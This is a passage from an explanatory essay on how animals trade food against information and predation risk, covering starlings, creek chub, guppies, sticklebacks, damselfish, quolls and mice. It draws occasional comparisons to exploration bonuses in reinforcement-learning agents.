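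Stephens's reasoning could extend to a feeder that a bird has never tried. If the bird needs 20 units by dusk and its usual feeder will give it 18, it has nothing to lose by trying the new one, whatever the odds. If it needs only 15, it should stay where it is that day. An agent with a fixed bonus weight β would assign the new feeder the same bonus in both cases. But the extension leaves out two things that matter for exploration, and the junco experiments tested neither. What the bird learns may help it on later days, and a predator may be waiting at the new feeder.

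### Starlings that pay for early news

Starlings will give up food to find out sooner whether they will get any. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let each bird choose between two lit keys by pecking one. Ten seconds later the bird received either food or nothing.

- The informative key led to food 20% of the time. It changed colour as soon as the bird pecked it, and the new colour showed whether food was coming.
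- The uninformative key led to food 50% of the time. It also changed to one of two colours, but the chance of food was 50% with either.

The bird could not use the early information to shorten the wait or change the result. Yet by the end of ten daily sessions, six starlings were choosing the informative key 99.9% of the time and losing 60% of the food they could have had. They had four hours of unrestricted food every afternoon, so they were not close to starving.

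The preference didn't weaken when the researchers lowered the informative key's chance of food to 15% and then to 10%. At 5% the birds varied, but on average they chose the informative key about 75% of the time. They abandoned it only when it never led to food. The birds understood what the colours meant. When they could choose between the colours directly, they usually preferred the one that guaranteed food to those that meant a 50% chance, and preferred those to the one that meant no food.

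In a second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the colour that announced food to one group, leaving only the colour that announced no food. These birds preferred the 50% key at first but ended up choosing the informative one 98% of the time, so it seems unlikely that they were after the thrill of a rare good sign. The information attracted birds only when it came early. When the informative colour appeared only after the ten-second wait, another group almost always chose the 50% key.

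Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the task to hunting. A predator that sees its prey is certain to escape gives up and looks for something else, so it spends hardly any time waiting for a failure it already knows about. Let p be the chance of a catch, s the time spent searching, t the length of a chase and h the time needed to eat the prey. If every chase lasts its full length, the predator's rate of intake is

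p / (s + t + ph)

If it can abandon hopeless chases immediately, only successful chases take time, and the rate becomes

p / (s + pt + ph)

They also argue that animals leave out the search time when comparing two options, because both options include it. Without s, the second rate is 1/(t + h), which no longer depends on p. This would explain why the starlings barely reacted as the odds got worse. The uninformative option gives p/(t + ph), which is lower unless a catch is certain.

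The claim that such a preference would maximize food in the wild is less certain, because real predators spend time searching. With a ten-second chase and chances of 20% and 50%, the informative prey gives more food only if the predator needs less than about 3.3 seconds to find its next target. In the experiment, trials were 25 seconds apart. Even if the starlings could have skipped every wait that ended without food, they would have earned about 27 rewards an hour from the informative key and 51 from the other. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that wild foragers mostly meet prey one at a time, not in pairs. A predator then only has to decide whether to start a chase, and a chase it can abandon immediately takes almost no time, so the bias may rarely do harm outside the laboratory.

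An agent with a bonus for information would also give up task reward for knowledge it can't use, like the agent that learns what is behind a door by falling into the pit. But the starlings weren't maximizing information. Both keys eventually revealed whether food was coming, and that result carries more information when the chance of food is 50% (1 bit) than when it is 20% (0.72 bits), because it is harder to predict. An agent rewarded for total information would choose the 50% key unless it discounted information by more than 28% for arriving ten seconds later. Even with that discount, its preference for the 20% key should have weakened when that key's chance of food fell to 10%, because the result then carried only 0.47 bits, but the starlings' preference stayed the same.

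The starlings' preference for the informative key also grew stronger as they learned what the colours meant, the opposite of what we would expect from curiosity. An exploration bonus is usually largest at the start and fades as the agent learns. The starlings' preference persisted through further weeks of training, at up to 420 trials a day, when they had little left to learn from the colours about how the keys worked.

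## Fish that weigh food and information against predators

The juncos and starlings fed without any threat from predators. In streams and lakes, the places with the most food are often the most dangerous, so a small fish has to decide how much risk a meal is worth. It also has to find out where the danger is, and some fish do that by swimming up to a predator and looking at it.

### Deaths per unit of food

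Gilliam and Fraser proposed in 1987 that an animal should feed where its risk of death per unit of food is lowest. This risk is the ratio μ/f, where μ is the death rate from predators and f is the rate at which the animal gets food.

Suppose a young fish can feed at a poor site, where μ is 0.02 per day and f is 4 units of food per day, or at a rich one, where μ is 0.08 and f is 10. The ratios are 0.005 and 0.008, so the poor site is better, although it gives less than half as much food. If the fish needs F units to grow to adult size, it has to feed for F/f days, and

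chance of surviving to adult size = e^(−μF/f)

If F is 100, the fish would spend 25 days at the poor site and have a 61% chance of surviving. At the rich site it would finish in 10 days, but its chance would be only 45%.

Gilliam and Fraser tested the rule on juvenile creek chub, a North American minnow, in experimental streams. The young fish had a refuge without food and two feeding areas with different numbers of worms and large, predatory chub. The researchers measured how fast the young fish fed and how often the predators caught them, then calculated how much extra food should draw them into the more dangerous area. According to Hammerschlag, Heithaus and Serafy (2010), the fish behaved much as the model predicted.

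The rule works best for an animal that has a fixed amount of food to collect and no deadline, so it suits juveniles that must grow before they can breed. If winter comes in 15 days, the fish in the example can collect only 60 units at the poor site. To reach 100, it has to spend about a week at the rich site, which lowers its chance of surviving to 50%.

The energy a fish burns can also change which site is better. If it burns 3 units a day and has no safe place to rest, it gains 1 unit a day at the poor site and 7 at the rich one. The risk per unit of growth is then 0.02 at the poor site and 0.011 at the rich one, so the rich site is better. Gilliam and Fraser's fish had a refuge where they could spend the rest of their time. A fish with a refuge burns roughly the same energy wherever it feeds, so the simpler ratio is the right one.

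Avoiding predators can greatly reduce how much an animal eats. In *The energetic costs of escaping predation in wild, schooling white mullet*, schools of ten mullet took an average of 9.8 bites when a cage with two live predators stood nearby and 33.8 when it didn't, although there were only five schools in each condition. *The Many Faces of Fear* (Preisser and Bolnick, 2008) describes grasshoppers that moved from nutritious grasses to poorer plants to avoid spiders. More of the grasshoppers died even when researchers had glued the spiders' jaws shut. Natural selection can still favour such caution if it reduces the chance of death from predators by more than it increases the chance of starvation.

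### More to lose

The μ/f rule prescribes the same choice for every animal with the same options. In 1994, Clark argued that an animal's caution should also depend on what it would lose by dying. He called this the asset-protection principle. An animal's assets are the offspring it can still expect to have, and their number depends on its size, its reserves and anything else that improves its prospects.

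Write V for those expected offspring and v for the number that one more unit of food would add. A day's feeding then changes the animal's prospects by about

f × v − μ × V

With v at 0.01, the two sites from the earlier example give these results:

| Expected offspring V | Poor site | Rich site | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.03 | +0.06 | Rich site |
| 1.5 | +0.01 | −0.02 | Poor site |
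| 3 | −0.02 | −0.14 | Hide |

The sites are the same in every row, and only the animal's prospects differ. The μ/f rule assumes a fixed target, whereas this calculation puts a value on each day's food, so it can favour the rich site even without a deadline.

Hunger has the opposite effect. If the animal in the last row were close to starving, a unit of food might be worth 0.05 offspring instead of 0.01, which would make hiding the worst choice and the rich site the best. So the principle implies that an animal with good prospects may still take a risk, but needs a better reason to do so.

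Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, summarizes two predictions of Clark's model. Animals should avoid predators more as they accumulate assets, but generally accept more danger late in the feeding season. The second prediction makes sense if an animal must reach a certain size before the season ends, because it has fewer days left to make up for a missed meal.

The agent in Golden Handcuffs similarly becomes cautious once it expects good rewards. The principle also fits the Atari agents that repeatedly moved close to dangerous skulls once they had few points left to lose.

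### Swimming up to the predator

Both calculations assume that the animal knows μ, but a fish can't tell from a distance whether a pike is hungry. Small fish often respond by leaving the shoal, approaching the predator and then darting back, which biologists call predator inspection. Dugatkin and Godin (1992), in *Predator inspection, shoaling and foraging under predation hazard in the Trinidadian guppy*, describe guppies inspecting predators alone or in pairs, and approaching the trunk and tail rather than the head.

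Fish often inspect predators, and novelty alone doesn't explain it. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, the fish inspected a model predator 1,092 times in 48 hours of observation, or about 23 times an hour. They made no inspections in 83% of the trials with a harmless unfamiliar object, compared with 18% of the trials with the model. Real inspections must usually be fairly safe if fish make them this often. If each one carried a 1% chance of death, the chance of at least one fish dying in an hour would be about 20%.

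A fish should inspect a predator only if what it might learn is worth the danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pike is hunting, a fish that feeds near a hunting pike has a 25% chance of dying, and the fish's future is worth 400 units of food. If the fish feeds without checking, it loses 0.2 × 0.25 × 400 = 20 units on average. Hiding means missing a 10-unit meal, so the fish should hide unless it can learn more. If it could find out first whether the pike was hunting, it would hide only 20% of the time and lose 2 units on average.

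The information is therefore worth 8 units, and the visit is worthwhile if its own risk of death is below 8/400, or 2%. A fish with twice as much to lose should accept only half that risk, in line with the asset-protection principle.

Only good news has value in this example, because a fish that finds the pike hunting will hide, as it would have done anyway. But an agent with a bonus for information gain would earn 2.3 bits for the bad news and only 0.3 for the useful good news, because the bad news is less likely and so changes the agent's beliefs more.

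### What inspection costs

Dugatkin reported in 1992 that a guppy's tendency to inspect predators predicts its risk of being eaten. He scored guppies on their reactions to a predator and then left them with a live smallmouth bass. After 60 hours, 40% of the timid guppies remained, compared with 15% of the intermediate ones and none of the boldest, according to Nesse and Williams's book *Why We Get Sick*.

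These fish had chosen how close to go, so the bold ones may have died because of some other trait. Milinski, Lüthi and colleagues (1997), in *Cooperation under predation risk*, point out that this choice can also make approaching look safer than it is, because fish that are good at escaping may go closer and still survive. The researchers removed the choice by using dead sticklebacks. A motor moved each stickleback on a wire towards one of six live pike at the speed of a natural inspection, stopped it between 10 and 60 cm away, and lifted it out after one to three seconds.

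The closer a stickleback came to the pike, the more likely the pike was to catch it. At the shortest distances, a single fish's risk of being caught was nearly 0.9. When two sticklebacks approached side by side, each faced about half that risk, since the pike never caught both. But when one fish trailed 7.5 cm behind the other, the leader took on almost 90% of their combined risk.

The experiment shows that distance itself matters, but it does not show how dangerous inspection is in nature, because a live stickleback can watch the pike, turn back earlier or flee. However, the pike gave little warning, and some of their strikes covered 50 cm.

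### Information, deterrence or status

The simplest explanation for inspection is that the fish learn whether the predator is currently dangerous. According to *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test*, this may help them escape, or return to feeding sooner if there is no threat. The rest of the shoal can benefit too, because the information passes from one fish to many others. The guppies in larger groups inspected more often, even though one might expect this shared benefit to make each fish leave inspecting to others, especially in a large shoal.

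Godin and Davis offered another explanation in their 1995 paper *Who dares, benefits*. They found that cichlid fish were less likely to attack guppies that approached them. An approach may show the predator that the guppy has seen it and is ready to flee, so the predator would do better to hunt something else. If so, inspection could make a guppy safer even if the guppy learned nothing.

Milinski and colleagues found no such effect. In a second experiment, they offered each pike two dead sticklebacks and imitated an inspection by moving one closer to the pike and then back beside the other. In a third of cases, the pike struck during the inspection, and over 90% of those strikes were at the inspector. In the other 85 cases, the pike struck after the inspector had returned and, if anything, slightly preferred it. The researchers calculated that they had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized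 deterrent effect.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. A dead fish on a wire can't show that it is alert, so the experiment rules out an effect of the approach alone but not one of a live fish's behaviour. Pike also ambush their prey, and a signal that discourages a cichlid may not discourage them. On the other hand, Godin and Davis's guppies chose whether to approach, so the cichlids may have been avoiding fish that were hard to catch for other reasons.

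Inspecting a predator might also bring status. Godin and Dugatkin reported in 1996 that female guppies preferred males that approached a predator more closely. But Budaev (2003) cites a study of sticklebacks in which middle-ranking fish inspected most, and the highest-ranking fish inspected as little as the lowest-ranking. If inspection were mainly a display of rank or courage, the highest-ranking fish should have inspected most.

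Budaev adds that fish from populations that live among more predators are shyer in many ways yet inspect predators more. This is easier to explain if the fish are seeking information, since knowing what a predator is doing matters more where predators are common. But deterring predators would also be more useful there. None of these experiments measured how much a fish learned from an inspection, and inspection could bring all three benefits.

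### Sampling under threat

Danger also affects how long an animal spends examining its food. In *Risk of predation makes foragers less choosy about their food*, Charalabidis, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues (2017) deprived 290 seed-eating ground beetles of food for 54 hours, then gave each one an hour alone with 20 dandelion seeds. The paper under 74 of the beetles carried the scent of a predatory beetle, 70 had clean paper, and the rest had paper with the scent of competitors.

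The beetles that smelled the predator waited longer before they moved, but then accepted their first seed sooner. Among beetles that had not yet accepted a seed, those that smelled the predator were 2.2 times as likely to accept one at any given moment as those on clean paper. The beetles that smelled the predator also ate more seeds in total, although they walked no faster and explored no more of the arena.

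Charalabidis and colleagues conclude that the beetles cut down on assessing the seeds, which takes time and may distract them from watching for predators. This suggests that danger can make an animal gather less information about its food without making it eat less. But the beetles had only one kind of seed, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted a worse one. They were also very hungry, which may explain why they ate more under threat while the mullet ate less.

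Information can also make an animal accept more danger. Parker, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, studied wild house mice in nine large enclosures. The mice could dig for seeds in trays of sand, some under plants and others in the open. The researchers placed a phantom decoy beside some trays. Each decoy was a ball of peanut butter, oats and honey in a steel container that let out the smell but kept the mice out.

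The researchers counted the seeds left in each tray every morning. In theory, a forager should leave a tray when its rate of finding food, H, falls to

H = C + P + MOC

where C is the energy cost of foraging and P is the cost of the predation risk. MOC, the missed opportunity cost, is what the animal gives up by not being somewhere else. If a mouse thinks it is missing less elsewhere, it should keep digging for longer.

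Without decoys, the odds of food remaining were 97% higher in exposed trays than in sheltered ones. A decoy reduced the odds in exposed trays by 51% and made no difference in sheltered ones. Parker and colleagues argue that the smell made the mice's surroundings seem like a good place to feed, which lowered the perceived missed opportunity cost. If the smell had simply attracted mice, they should have eaten more from the sheltered trays as well. The evidence that decoys changed the response to risk was weaker when the analysis included the enclosures without any decoys.

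The decoy didn't provide more food or make the open ground safer, but it changed how much danger the mice would accept. This mistake did them no harm because fences and netting kept predators out. It could harm them outside the enclosures, and the researchers hoped to use it to catch mice in wheat fields. The odds of a capture were 96% higher in traps with a decoy outside than in traps baited only with wheat. But the overall comparison was inconclusive, and traps with the decoy inside did about as well, so the smell alone may have drawn the mice in.

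### Do bolder animals die sooner?

Dugatkin's guppies suggest that they do, but a study of wild birds found no such link. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, fitted the birds with electronic leg tags that recorded every visit to a feeder. They frightened the birds with recorded alarm calls, a stuffed merlin (a small falcon) or both, and measured how long each bird took to return. Some chickadees returned within minutes and others after hours, and these differences lasted for months.

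Of the 79 birds, 44 were still using the feeders the following winter. Neither a quick return nor a high feeding rate predicted which ones survived. The sample was small and the estimates were imprecise. For each step on the logarithmic scale, the margin of error around each estimate ran from less than half to about one and a half times the odds of survival. The researchers also had to assume that any bird they no longer detected had died.

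The birds generally came back sooner in cold weather, when they needed more energy, as state-dependent caution predicts. Mathot and colleagues suggest that differences in energy needs between individuals could hide the danger of boldness. A bird that burns more energy has to take more risks to feed itself, but it may also be a stronger flier and better at escaping. Mathot's team couldn't test this because they had no data on what killed the birds.

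Reviews that combine many studies also disagree. In 2008, Smith and Blumstein found that bolder animals had more offspring but shorter lives. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä's *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival* (2020) found no general tendency for risk-takers to die sooner. Behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in survival, and in the wild, risk-takers lived longer. Mathot and colleagues report that a 2021 review also found little evidence that risk-taking predicts survival.

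The guppy result may be an exception because the fish were shut in with a bass for 60 hours. Boldness gains a guppy in a tank little to offset the danger, whereas a bold chickadee gets extra food that can help it survive a cold night. The studies also measured different traits, and a fish that inspects often isn't necessarily bold in other ways. Budaev reports that guppies' tendency to inspect correlated with their tendency to explore but not with their fearfulness.

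If animals adjust their risks to their condition, the ones that take the most risks in the wild will include many whose good condition makes those risks less dangerous. Their survival is then weak evidence of what would happen to an average animal that behaved the same way. To find out, researchers would have to assign each animal's level of risk at random, as Milinski and colleagues did with their dead sticklebacks.

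## Reef fish that fear anything new and quolls that ate poisonous toads

A guppy that swims up to a pike already treats it as a possible threat, but many young animals face predators they have never met and have no inherited fear of. One mistake can kill them. They can protect themselves by fearing everything unfamiliar, which biologists call neophobia. Some fish become neophobic after a few days in a dangerous place. The northern quoll, a cat-sized Australian marsupial, wasn't cautious enough when poisonous cane toads reached its habitat, and many quolls died after attacking the toads.

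### Four days of alarm

When a predator bites a fish, the damaged skin releases chemicals that frighten other fish of the same species. In 2013, Brown, Ferrari and colleagues exposed captive fish and amphibian larvae to such alarm cues several times a day for four days, to make their surroundings seem dangerous without using a predator. According to *Living in a risky world* (Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues, 2015), the animals then reacted fearfully to any new smell, while animals kept in safe conditions did not. Brown and colleagues called this "phenotypically plastic neophobia", meaning that whether an animal develops the fear depends on its experience. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in another species.

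Ferrari and colleagues used the method on whitetail damselfish from the Great Barrier Reef. The larvae drift in the open sea for about three weeks before settling on a reef, where predators eat more than 60% of them within a day or two. A larva cannot know beforehand which predators live on its reef. The researchers caught fish that were about to settle and divided them between high-risk and low-risk tanks. Three times a day for four days, they added alarm cues from the cut skin of dead damselfish to the high-risk tanks and plain seawater to the low-risk ones.

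They then gave each fish some food, released the smell of an unfamiliar predator and measured how often it fed and how much it moved. Fish from the high-risk tanks fed and moved less, while fish from the low-risk tanks reacted no more to the smell than to seawater. The high-risk fish also responded about 60% faster when an object dropped into the water, and their metabolism returned to its resting rate about 35% sooner after handling.

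A fish that fears a predator's smell may simply recognize the predator, so the researchers also tested newly caught damselfish with the smell of a harmless fish and with almond extract, which no damselfish has reason to fear. The fish reacted about equally strongly to all three smells and ignored seawater. Other damselfish that had spent ten days in safe tanks ignored all four.

So the newly caught fish were neophobic before the experiment began, and the alarm cues probably maintained a fear that would otherwise have disappeared within days. In fish that had already spent ten days in safety, four days of alarm cues brought the fear back and cut activity by about half. But after the treatments, the researchers tested only the predator's smell and seawater, so these later results don't show whether the fish still feared harmless smells.

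### Surviving the first encounter

An animal can be right to fear something that is probably harmless. Suppose a fish misses 1 unit of food whenever it flees from a new smell. If it stays and the smell comes from a predator, it has a 25% chance of losing a future worth 400 units, an average loss of 100. The fish should therefore flee if more than 1% of new smells come from predators, because 1% of 100 is the 1 unit it misses by fleeing. On a reef where 5% of them do, it should flee from every new smell, even though 19 out of 20 are harmless. If only one in a thousand came from a predator, it should keep eating.

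Ferrari and colleagues tested whether the high-risk fish were safer by putting groups of four damselfish into outdoor pools with one predator for 22 hours. The predator was either a lizardfish, which lies in wait, or a moonwrasse, which chases its prey. More of the high-risk fish survived with both. With lizardfish, the difference was about 2.2 standard deviations, which is very large, but it came from only 15 pools. The advantage was less clear with the 16 moonwrasses, where its average was about 0.65 times its standard deviation between wrasses.

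These fish differed in several ways when they met a predator, including their reaction speed, so neophobia may not be the only reason they survived. Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015), in *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey*, followed juvenile fish in the wild after exposing them to either high-risk or low-risk conditions. Only some fish in each group had learned to recognize predators. High risk and training both affected survival, and neither changed the effect of the other. Fish from high-risk conditions survived better even when they knew nothing about particular predators.

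On patches of live coral in the wild, damselfish exposed to alarm cues stayed closer to shelter and survived four times as well as unexposed fish.

### The price of fear and how long it lasts

Like the mullet near caged predators, the high-risk damselfish ate less when afraid, even though their tank held no predator. *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* adds that such defences can use a lot of energy and take time from other activities that help an animal reproduce.

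Fear can also interfere with learning. Chivers, McCormick and colleagues (2014), in *Background level of risk determines how prey categorize predators and non-predators*, found that damselfish from a high-risk background did not learn that a smell was harmless. They suggest that wrongly treating a smell as safe does more harm where danger is common. Other experiments found that neophobic fish soon learn to ignore harmless things, so the effect probably depends on how dangerous the surroundings seem and how the fish become familiar with the smell.

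Neophobia can fade with familiarity, as an exploration bonus does. But the bonus draws the agent towards what it needs to learn about, while fear keeps the animal away, so a sufficiently frightened animal may never learn that something new is harmless. The damselfish also behaved as if the weight they gave to novelty depended on recent danger, unlike an agent with a fixed β.

How long the fear lasts depends heavily on age. In damselfish that had just settled, the fear was as strong two weeks after the last alarm cue as it had been the day after. In those that had first spent ten days in safe tanks, the fear was gone by the eighth day. Joyce, Demers and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids*, found that young cichlids about 18 mm long avoided new things a day after exposure but not three weeks after. Adults about 50 mm long never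 developed the fear. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* describes such fears as especially long-lasting in animals that acquire them early, even before hatching.

Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, tested wild guppies in streams with many predators and found that neophobia also varied with water speed, pool width and the complexity of the surroundings. All three may affect how well a fish can see or smell what is nearby. This fits the idea that animals rely on general fear when they can't get good information about a particular danger.

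### When the first taste kills

People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935, and the toads have since spread across northern Australia. Quolls eat frogs, but cane toads carry toxins very different from those of native frogs. Soon after the toads reached Kakadu National Park, quoll numbers collapsed and several populations died out.

Animals normally learn to avoid the taste of a bad food by eating some and feeling sick afterwards, which psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. One experience can be enough, and the aversion is strongest when the food is new to them, but the animal has to survive to learn anything. Suppose toads kill a share q of the predators that attack one for the first time, and the survivors never attack another. If q is 5%, 95 out of 100 predators learn to leave toads alone, but if q is 95%, only five do. Better memory or faster learning wouldn't help the other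 95, because their first attack kills them.

A quoll that bites a large toad is in the same position as the agent that opens the door to the pit. An exploration bonus would also make the quoll more likely to attack the unfamiliar prey.

A predator can learn to avoid toads by trial and error only if it survives the dose of toxin. Ward Fear (2016) explains that small predators attack small toads, which don't contain enough toxin to kill them. The first toads to arrive in an area tend to be very large, so a large predator's first toad is often the most dangerous one it will ever meet. Marbled frogs survive alongside cane toads mainly by quickly learning to avoid them, according to *Adjusting to a toxic invader* (2010).

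Fish that attack toad tadpoles can also learn from repeated sampling. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* compared rainbowfish from areas with and without cane toads. On the third day of testing, fish from toad-free areas still attacked toad tadpoles about twice per trial, compared with once every four trials for fish from toad areas. The inexperienced fish eventually attacked less too. Fish from toad areas also avoided harmless native tadpoles, so they missed some food by being cautious.

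### A toad that only causes nausea

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) gave each of 31 young captive-bred quolls a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, too small to kill a quoll. The toad contained thiabendazole, a worming drug that causes nausea at the dose they used. Another 31 quolls received no toad. The training is a little like letting an agent defer to a mentor, because people who already understood the danger controlled the quolls' first encounter with it.

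A day or two later, the researchers tested some of the quolls with a small live toad. For the untrained quolls, they kept the toad behind mesh so that the quolls could not learn from its taste. Four untrained males attacked the mesh. One trained male bit his toad and let it go unharmed, and no female attacked.

The researchers then fitted all 62 quolls with radio collars and released them at five sites where toads lived. Within hours, they saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, go into convulsions and die.

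| Group | Estimated chance of surviving each day | Deaths traced to toads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained males | 88% | 2 |
| Untrained males | 58% | 5 |
| Trained females | 94% | 0 |
| Untrained females | 84% | 0 |

The trained quolls did better even though they didn't meet fewer toads. Along the routes the researchers checked, trained quolls had encountered 5.3 adult toads on average and untrained ones 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

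The daily figures understate survival. At a daily survival rate of 58%, fewer than one in 200 untrained males would be alive after ten days, yet the researchers found only five of the 17 dead. The estimates partly reflect animals leaving the area rather than dying, so they are more useful for comparing the groups than for predicting how many quolls would live.

The evidence is strongest for males. Training was also associated with better survival in females, but the researchers didn't trace any female's death to a toad. O'Donnell and colleagues point out that the worming drug may have helped the trained quolls by reducing their parasites. Giving the untrained quolls the same drug in ordinary food would have separated this effect from that of learning about toads.

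Female quolls are naturally more cautious with large, unfamiliar prey. Males are bolder and often bite without sniffing first, which makes them more likely to hit the toad's poison glands. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that a female may therefore get a bad taste and learn from it, while a male would get a fatal dose. Even without training, small differences in how an animal approaches something new can affect whether it survives to learn from the encounter.

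The two trained males that died had attacked large toads. The bait may not have made them sick enough. They had also learned from a tiny, motionless toad, so they may not have recognized a big one that moved and made sounds as the same animal. Most of the monitoring lasted only about a week, although at least four of the released quolls were still alive four months later.

### Teaching wild predators

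Training captive animals one by one can't protect a whole species. O'Donnell and colleagues proposed dropping baits from aircraft ahead of the advancing toads, so that wild quolls would learn to avoid toads before meeting a live one. Reducing the number of toads would be less useful, because a single toad can kill a quoll.

Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, tried the approach on freshwater crocodiles. Eating toads had reduced some crocodile populations by more than 70%. The researchers removed the poison from 2,395 toad carcasses, added a chemical that causes nausea, and put the carcasses out in four gorge systems. Cameras showed that the crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but kept eating chicken, so they had learned to avoid toads in particular and had not become afraid of baits or lost their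 appetite. Earlier work with bluetongue lizards, including *Reducing the impact of a toxic invader by inducing taste aversion* by Price-Rees, Webb and Shine, also gave encouraging results, and Ward-Fear reports that trained lizards survived better in the wild.

The lesson doesn't always last or transfer. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* describes large lizards called yellow-spotted monitors that learned to refuse toad-meat sausages but later ate toads. The lizards may have forgotten the lesson, or they may have learned to avoid only the sausages, which taste like toads but don't look or move like them.

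In areas without toads, about 40% of the monitors tested refused a toad's leg, although they readily ate other food. In areas the toads have invaded, monitors soon stop eating them almost entirely, and this avoidance persists for at least 80 years. Predators have to learn from bait before the toads arrive, and only the animals that eat it learn. Once toads are breeding in an area, later generations of predators could learn the same lesson from small toads.

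### Thirteen generations without predators

In 2003, conservationists moved some northern quolls to islands without toads. The islands also had no cats or dingoes, which hunt quolls on the mainland. In 2018, Jolly, Webb and Phillips reported that quolls from one of these islands no longer avoided the scents of cats and dingoes, after only 13 generations of separation. Mainland quolls avoided both scents, as did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator.

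The captive-born mainland quolls had no chance to learn the fear from an attack, which suggests that it is at least partly inherited. Only strong selection, or something besides selection, could have removed it so quickly. Suppose that 5% of the island's first quolls lacked the fear and passed this on to their young. If fearless quolls had 10% more offspring than the others in every generation, they would make up only 15% of the population after 13 generations. They would need about 50% more offspring to reach 91%. Fear could make that much difference on a crowded island, where a quoll that stops feeding at every suspicious smell loses food to its neighbours. The small founding group may also have differed from the mainland quolls by chance.

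The same thing happens on other islands and in fenced reserves. *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits* explains that animals in such havens can lose their defences through evolution, changes during their own lives, or both. They often survive less well when people move them to places with predators. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* cites an estimate that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, largely because island animals were so vulnerable to introduced predators and human hunters. The paper itself studies an exception, a population of island rattlesnakes that is more defensive than usual.

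One predator species may be enough to preserve some defences. *What Need for Speed?* measured how fast lizards from different islands could run. Lizards were slowest on islands with no predators, faster on islands that had predators other than cats or martens, and fastest where cats or martens hunted them. The paper also notes that tammar wallabies stay wary where a single predator species remains.

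Some differences in caution come from experience within one lifetime. Animals from dangerous habitats tend to be more neophobic, whether they learned the fear or inherited it, and *A neuro-behavioural model of neophobia*, a 2026 review, proposes experiments to separate the two. The distinction matters to anyone planning a release, because a few days of alarm cues might restore a fear that an animal can still develop, but they can't be relied on to replace a response that its population has lost.

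*Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* (Martin, 2014) shows that inexperience can be deadly even when a species has long lived with a predator. Farm-reared crayfish ignored the smell of largemouth bass, while wild-caught crayfish of the same species reacted strongly. When Martin tethered crayfish outdoors, predators took the farmed ones at three times the rate of the wild-caught ones.

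### The wrong kind of caution

Recent danger, inheritance and safe training can all prepare an animal for something it has never met, but only if the new place resembles the one that prepared it. Chemical alarm cues protect damselfish on healthy reefs, for example, but failed to do so on degraded coral. Fish exposed to the cues there didn't become neophobic, and far more fish died than on live coral, whether or not they had received the cues.

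A warning can also produce a response that protects prey from one predator but not another. In experiments with wood frog tadpoles, 67% of those exposed to alarm cues as eggs survived a day with a beetle larva that ambushes its prey, compared with 19% of unexposed tadpoles. With young trout, which chase their prey, 15% of the exposed tadpoles survived, compared with 38% of the unexposed ones. Crayfish also caught more of the exposed tadpoles.

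The likely reason is that early danger changed how the tadpoles moved. Those exposed to alarm cues after hatching were about 12% more active than the others, perhaps because they were trying to feed and grow quickly between threats. A fast-moving tadpole can get past a beetle larva before the larva strikes, but is easier for a trout to notice. The alarm cues indicated that something nearby was killing tadpoles, but not how it hunted.

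## Mice that approach an unfamiliar object

Many animals approach an unfamiliar object, back off and approach again. They are more cautious than the male quolls, which bit toads too readily, but less cautious than the frightened damselfish, which kept away from harmless smells. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) filmed mice repeatedly approaching and retreating from a harmless toy. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) reproduced this behaviour with an artificial agent that receives an exploration bonus and gives extra weight to the risk of being killed.

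### Nose first, tail behind

Each mouse first spent 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty square arena, 60 cm across. The researchers then taped an object, usually a toy building block, to the floor near one corner. For 25 minutes a day over at least four days, the mouse was free to visit or ignore the object, which neither provided food nor caused harm.

A visit began when the mouse's nose or tail came within 7 cm of the object's centre. Akiti and colleagues called a visit "tail-behind" if the nose stayed closer to the object than the tail throughout, and "tail-exposed" if the tail was closer at any point. They interpret tail-behind visits as risk assessment and tail-exposed visits as engagement.

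In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached with their tails behind them. Some later began to expose their tails during the first day, while others never did. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day had a correlation of 0.87 with its time there on the second day and 0.66 with its time on the fourth. The time it had spent in the object's corner before the object was there predicted very little.

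Nine other mice had already encountered their object in their home cages. When they found it in the arena, they too kept their tails behind them at first, but they soon exposed their tails and spent more time near the object than mice that had never seen it. So a familiar object in an unexpected place seems enough to make a mouse cautious, and a completely new one keeps it cautious for longer.

### A default guess about danger

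Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use as a signal, is best known for its role in learning about rewards. Some dopamine neurons also respond to new things, and in 2002 Kakade and Dayan suggested that this response might act as an exploration bonus, leading an animal to treat anything new as promising until it learns otherwise.

Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that the dopamine response to a new smell depends on where in the brain the dopamine goes. They recorded from dopamine neurons that supply the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Neurons supplying its rear, or tail, responded strongly the first time a mouse encountered a new smell. Those supplying the ventral striatum, an area associated with reward, did not respond until the mice had learned that water followed the smell.

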